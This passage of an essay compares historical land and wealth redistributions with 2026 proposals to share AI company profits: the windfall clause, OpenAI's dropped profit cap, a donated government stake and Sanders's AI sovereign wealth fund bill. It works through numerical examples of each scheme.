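The results best match who held power afterwards. The American settlers and the Guatemalan peasants lost their land as soon as a government that sided with the old owners took over. But it is close to a truism that a reset lasts as long as its supporters are in charge. The French case is more informative because the old owners' side returned to power and still let the new owners keep the land.

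The number of beneficiaries only partly explains why some reforms lasted and others were reversed. One Guatemalan in six belonged to a family that had received land, probably a larger share than in France, and the reform still collapsed. The French beneficiaries included officials, lawyers and merchants with money and influence, whereas the Guatemalan peasants had no weapons and the freed people of 1865 could not yet vote. Congress made the Southern states give black men the vote two years later, but by then the former owners had the land back.

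The kind of title the new owners held may also have mattered. Sherman's settlers had only permission to occupy their plots, and many Guatemalans held theirs for life, so a hostile government could end their rights by cancelling a permit. French buyers held deeds, and by 1814 much of the land had been resold. Most Japanese tenants finished paying for their land within a year or two. Speed therefore seems to help mainly by turning recipients into full owners before the politics change. A quick transfer did not protect Guatemala's reform, which took less than two years. Time did not protect the East German state's holdings either, though it had held some of them for forty years.

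Compensation is the hardest of these factors to judge. Japanese landlords received almost nothing in real terms and never recovered their fields, while Guatemalan owners were offered bonds and their allies overthrew the government. Compensation seems to affect whether owners keep trying to undo a reset more than whether they can. The French payment came eleven years after the king had promised the buyers they could keep their land, and it helped end a dispute that the promise had not settled.

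## How AI windfall proposals compare with the record

The Californian billionaires who fought Proposition 40 would have had to start paying within a year. A company that signs a windfall clause will probably never owe anything under it, so it has much less reason to resist. The proposals that reached Washington in 2026 are closer to the Californian case, because AI companies would hand over shares immediately, either as a gift or under a levy.

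### What a company would owe under the windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues tie payments to the size of the world economy. In the scheme they sketch as an illustration, a company that has signed works out its yearly profit before tax as a share of world output and gives away a rising part of each slice:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
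| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion in a year and the company makes a profit of $2 trillion, or 2 per cent of world output. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, a little over 10 per cent of its profit. With half the profit, it would owe $9 billion, or less than 1 per cent.

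Each rate applies only to its own slice of profit, so a company's bill never jumps and it always keeps more if it earns more. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profit had reached 1 per cent of world output. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made more than 0.1 per cent. A signer would probably pay nothing for years and then, for a while, about 1 per cent of its profit, which is what large American companies already tend to give to charity. Those small payments would expose faults in the system while little money was at stake. Because the company would owe a share of each year's profit, inflation could not shrink its bill the way it shrank the instalments that French owners owed after 1945.

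The money would go to a distributor, an organisation that spends it for the benefit of others. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open but assume that it should serve the whole world. People might elect some of its managers or be able to sue over misuse of the money. The companies could have some influence over the spending, to encourage them to sign, although one purpose of the clause is to stop a few powerful firms from making such choices alone.

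### Whether the promise would hold

American courts would treat the clause as an ordinary binding contract between the company and the distributor if the distributor did something in return, such as setting up the payment system. Even a bare promise to a charity can bind the giver once others have acted on it. The early payments would also help, because a company that had paid for years would find it hard to argue that its promise was never serious.

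Directors have duties to their shareholders, who might sue to stop a gift of $200 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, judge a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect when they made it. They compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5 billion from them. That would be absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were a reasonable deal when Facebook granted them.

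To show how cheap the promise would be, *The Windfall Clause* uses the example of a company with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. It discounts the payments at 10 per cent a year and gets an expected cost of about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Its formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.

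Either sum is small for a company that might earn trillions, but the cost rises steeply as the windfall becomes closer and more likely. If the chance were 10 per cent and the same payments started in ten years, the promise would cost about $207 billion. Directors would struggle to defend spending that much on goodwill, so the legal argument for signing gets weaker just as companies become less willing to sign.

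Enforcement is the most serious objection. A company that earned 2 per cent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on earth, and it could outspend the distributor in court or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a good record, making the company pay the distributor's legal costs, and giving distributors shares in the company and access to any AI that might help it in a lawsuit. That access would be hard to rely on, since the company would have to supply the AI to its opponent. They concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

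AI windfall proposals guard better against ordinary evasion. The contract would count the profits of every subsidiary, so moving money around the group would not reduce what the company owed. A company could not lawfully pay out the windfall as dividends first, because it has to cover its debts before it pays shareholders. If it sold its AI business to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit.

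Proposals based on profits would miss a company that makes little profit because it spends everything on growth. Fortune (2026) cites internal projections that OpenAI will lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. A company could become very valuable over such a period and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention market value as an alternative measure, since shareholders would object if managers tried to lower it. A company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, though it could pay in new shares.

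### Why a company might sign, and why investors might mind

Investors may prefer to back a rival that has not signed the clause, because they would keep more of its winnings. The clause would then hold back the companies most willing to share. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could pay the distributor in shares and sell new investors a class of shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits. New investors would lose little by backing the company, but the distributor's shares would be worth less each time it raised money this way. They write that the clause may not be worth pursuing if no version of it can avoid bad incentives.

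A related worry is that companies would turn down good projects. A project that earns 20 per cent before tax returns 15 per cent after 25 per cent corporate tax. If the company could deduct its payments under the clause, the return would fall to 12 per cent in the 20 per cent bracket and 7.5 per cent in the 50 per cent bracket. A return of 7.5 per cent would stop a lot of investment, but only a company earning more than a tenth of world output would face it.

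Signing early may also benefit the companies themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which firms can get ahead by neglecting safety. When no firm has a clear lead, there is often a clause that makes every firm safer and better off on average.

In a hypothetical example of how that could happen, two equally matched companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both run all their safety checks, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one skips the checks, it is certain to finish first, but its system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize and makes each company lose 20. The company that skips expects 60 minus 8, or 52, which is more than the 50 it would expect if both ran the checks. If both skip, each expects only 22.

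Now suppose both companies have agreed that the winner will give away 30 per cent of the prize. A careful company expects 35 if its rival is careful too, and would expect 34 if it skipped the checks. Each company now does better by being careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and 35 is much better than 22. The result also depends on disasters hurting the companies and not only everyone else. A company that was far ahead could win without skipping any checks, so it would have little to gain from signing.

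The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, argues in *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the clause would come too late, taking effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree, and that it would be better to share ownership before then. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered a fund that would hold AI shares for the public. They thought it would get companies used to paying before large sums were at stake and could give citizens votes as well as money.

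They still thought companies would find the clause easier to accept, because a stake handed over now costs far more than a payment that will probably never fall due. Buying large stakes would be extremely expensive. If the government took them instead, it would face intense opposition, and owners might sue for compensation under the constitution.

### The cap that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had already made a similar promise in 2019, when it first took money from outside investors. It capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. This was in effect a windfall clause with a 100 per cent rate and a very high threshold.

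In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement by turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a public mission written into its purpose (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The nonprofit still controls the company, but the cap is gone and the nonprofit now holds ordinary equity. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change, valued that stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. That is a little under a quarter of the company at the $852 billion valuation investors gave it in March.

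Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under the 100-fold cap, and the company paid out $1 trillion. Under the cap, investors would have taken all of it and the nonprofit nothing. With a quarter of the shares, the nonprofit would get $250 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap but would get $2.5 trillion with its shares. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the payout were about $1.3 trillion. The real caps differed between investors, but the pattern would be similar. The change left the nonprofit better off in most plausible outcomes and worse off in the extreme ones, which are the only outcomes the windfall clause is meant for.

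The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after winning 20 concessions. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AI benefits everyone, and a nonprofit committee can block a model's release. But by September 2026 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its powers afterwards.

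The cap lasted about six years and never produced a payment. The nonprofit that would have received the excess also controlled the company that would have owed it, so no outside party had a contract to enforce. An independent distributor would make a windfall clause harder to drop. But the distributor might also trade its claim for a large stake now, because a charity that wants to start spending has good reason to prefer that to a remote chance of trillions.

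### A gift of shares

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered the Trump administration shares in the company in 2025. According to Semafor, he had in mind a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, the federal government's investment accounts for children. In April 2026, OpenAI published a version of the idea, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. OpenAI called its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

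In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share. At the March valuation, OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Alaska paid its residents $1,000 each in 2025. For a fund holding only the OpenAI stake to pay every American that much at the same payout rate, the company would have to be worth about $136 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

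President Trump has said the American public could become "a partner" in the industry. Semafor reported in June that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured putting the shares into Trump Accounts, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund. They had made no decision, and Microsoft and Meta had reacted coolly. The talks were still "very preliminary" in early July, according to the most recent account, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The government took its stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law, but a deal with AI companies would probably need a new act of Congress.

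Some investors in the AI companies told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. Washington decides when OpenAI may release its most powerful models, and would profit from an early release if it were a shareholder. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, a stake that would give the government a financial interest in helping such companies grow.

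The government's existing stakes are not an encouraging model for sharing money with the public. Fortune's June article cites a Cato Institute estimate that the government holds stakes in about 20 companies. Fortune (2026) reported a month later that the stakes were hard to trace, because unlisted companies file no public accounts with the financial regulator. The government had also given up its right under an earlier grant to share in Intel's profits.

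### Half the shares by law

U.S. Senator Sanders released the text of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company with sales of more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to the government to give it half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, and someone who had owned a tenth of the company would own a twentieth. The company would keep all its cash and machinery. French companies that paid the 1945 levy in shares also kept theirs, but they gave up about one share in twenty.

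A seven-member commission would hold the shares in a fund. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The commission would vote the shares and put its own representatives on company boards. These representatives could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without risking a shareholder lawsuit.

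Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion in shares. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. But the fund may not sell its shares, and Sanders told Roll Call (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026) that the money would come from dividends. He acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit. If the companies paid dividends of 1 per cent of their value, which would be generous for firms losing money, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

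His office also argues that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The fund would own half of each company, so it would lose as much as all the other shareholders together, which would hurt people who had come to rely on the payments.

The levy is less of a one-off than described, because a company that later issued more shares would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth 100 after the levy, split equally between the fund and private owners, and it raises 10 from new investors. The company is now worth 110, so the fund's half is worth 55. The new investors hold 10, which leaves the original private owners with 45, down from 50.

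This rule stops companies from diluting the public's share, but it works like a 50 per cent tax on new capital in an industry that needs a great deal of it. Owners would agree to a new investment only if they expected it to earn well above its cost. This resembles debt overhang, with the fund in the creditor's place. Companies could avoid the charge by borrowing, but that would leave them with more debt.

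The threshold also gives companies near it a strong reason to stop growing, because one with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would hand over half its shares. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their brackets to avoid this kind of jump. Related companies count as one, so splitting up would not help, but a young company might sell itself to a foreign buyer or delay a product launch.

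The bill is unlikely to become law. Roll Call cited Republican control of Congress, and Trump prefers voluntary stakes. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### The three proposals side by side

| | Windfall clause | Donated stake | Sanders's levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profits above 0.1% of world output, with large payments above 1% | Agreement between the company and the government | AI sales above $200 million a year |
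| Reference date | None, since the company pays on each year's profit | The day of the gift | None in the past |
| Ways out | Not signing, or reporting low profits | Not giving | Staying small or moving abroad |
| Form of payment | Cash, or possibly shares | Shares | New shares with votes |
| Recipients | People anywhere in the world | American households | Americans, as Congress decides |
| Who could undo it | The company and the distributor together | The government that holds the shares | Congress or the courts |

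The windfall clause comes closer than the levies after either world war to meeting Eichengreen's conditions for a levy that need not harm saving. Companies would know the trigger in advance, and nobody could bring about a profit of 1 per cent of world output just to tax it. But under the Sanders bill, a later Congress could lower the threshold or raise the rate whenever it wanted money.

Unlike West Germany's 50 per cent levy, the Sanders bill has no past reference date, but shareholders would find it hard to avoid because it falls on the company. A shareholder who sells only passes the loss to someone else. If investors thought the bill had a one-in-ten chance of passing, the shares should already be worth about 5 per cent less, whoever held them.

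Companies have more ways to avoid the tax than their shareholders do. According to a summary quoted by Roll Call, the bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid it. Those rules would have to cover assets that differ widely in how easily they move. A data centre is almost as immovable as a Japanese rice field, but researchers can change employers and a company can quickly copy a trained model to another country. California's Proposition 42 would not help the companies, because it restricts only the state's own taxes.

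Payment in shares suits companies with high valuations and little cash, and it gives the public part of any later growth. The creditors who signed the London agreement of 1953 had no such part in West Germany's boom. But someone has to hold and vote the shares. Managers gained influence over the former zaibatsu companies because thousands of small shareholders could not act together. Sanders's commission would avoid that by voting as a single owner, and would also give seven political appointees half the votes in competing companies. The bill forbids them to coordinate those companies' conduct, but that would be hard to police when the same seven people instruct all the boards.

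A donated stake of 5 per cent would give the government little control, and OpenAI may like it for that reason. It would also be easy to undo, since the government could sell the shares at any time unless a law prevented it. The Trump Accounts that Bessent prefers would be more secure, because shares in a child's own name are harder for a later government to take back than shares in a federal fund. Land recipients in past reforms likewise kept their plots most securely when they held full title. The children could presumably sell their shares one day, as many Japanese employees did, so ownership might not stay widely spread for long.

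### Where the comparison is weakest

Past resets mostly divided losses that somebody had to bear. AI profits involve no such loss, so a government can leave them alone without causing an immediate crisis. The comparison is closer if AI also puts many people out of work, because they would have a visible loss, as claimants in West Germany did. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that loss to be nobody's fault, which was also the strongest argument of people in West Germany who had been bombed out or expelled from their homes.

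Sanders's bill opens by claiming that AI gets its value from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, and that a few oligarchs have in effect stolen them. This is a compensatory argument, like the one for wartime taxes on the rich. It would justify paying writers and programmers better than it would justify paying every American the same sum, and it doesn't justify leaving out people in other countries, whose books also went into the training data.

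The closest historical match for taxing gains is probably the tax on war profits, which disappointed in France because officials struggled to tell new wealth from old. The Sanders bill has a similar problem with companies such as Microsoft or Google, which use AI throughout their business. They would have to split off their AI operations before paying, and would have a strong incentive to leave little of value in them. The windfall clause avoids this problem by counting all of a company's profits, whatever their source.

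Proposals to share the windfall with people abroad also have little precedent. Past levies relied on a sense of obligation among fellow citizens, and even the Babylonian and biblical debt releases seem to have left foreigners out. The exceptions, such as the London agreement, came from governments that wanted something from the debtor. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that worldwide giving does more good, and their example supports this. The $488 billion a year in it would give about $49 to each of ten billion people, or about $1,400 to each of 350 million Americans, and $49 matters far more to a farmer in Malawi than $1,400 does to the average American. But no election has tested whether American voters would give up $1,400 for that reason.

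A company can promise to share an AI windfall without asking voters, but its own government could still tax the windfall first. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a fair and widely accepted tax replace payments under the clause, though not a badly designed national tax. They suggest that an independent body decide which taxes qualify. If the US Congress wanted the money, it would be unlikely to accept that body's ruling.

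An AI levy would be easier to run than any of the post-war levies because it would cover only a few companies. The French tax office had to value farms and furniture, whereas AI companies can be valued from stock markets or recent share sales. But a few rich owners can organise against a levy more easily than millions of small ones, as California's billionaires showed in their campaign against Proposition 40. The ten zaibatsu families could do little to organise opposition because a foreign army was occupying Japan.

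Ownership may widen. Semafor expects both OpenAI and Anthropic, its main American rival, to sell shares to the public at valuations of around $1 trillion. Pension funds would then own part of them, and opponents of a levy could tell savers that their retirement was at risk, as the campaign for Proposition 42 did. This is a practical reason to settle the public's share before the companies list, when fewer people stand to lose, but it also gives the companies a reason to delay a settlement until after they list.

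The Allied occupiers could impose a currency reform in Germany and break up business groups in Japan without facing the voters who lost out. No government now has that freedom, but the United States still has considerable power over its AI companies. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and Semafor's reporter thought these could become a way to press companies to give up equity. Officials may prefer not to use that power for redistribution, just as their predecessors held up the German levy in 1948.

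Other governments are in a much weaker position because most have no large AI company of their own and can tax an American one only on the business it does with their citizens. People in those countries would receive nothing from a donated stake or from Sanders's fund. They could receive money under a windfall clause, but if the company stopped paying, they would depend on a distributor suing it in a foreign court.
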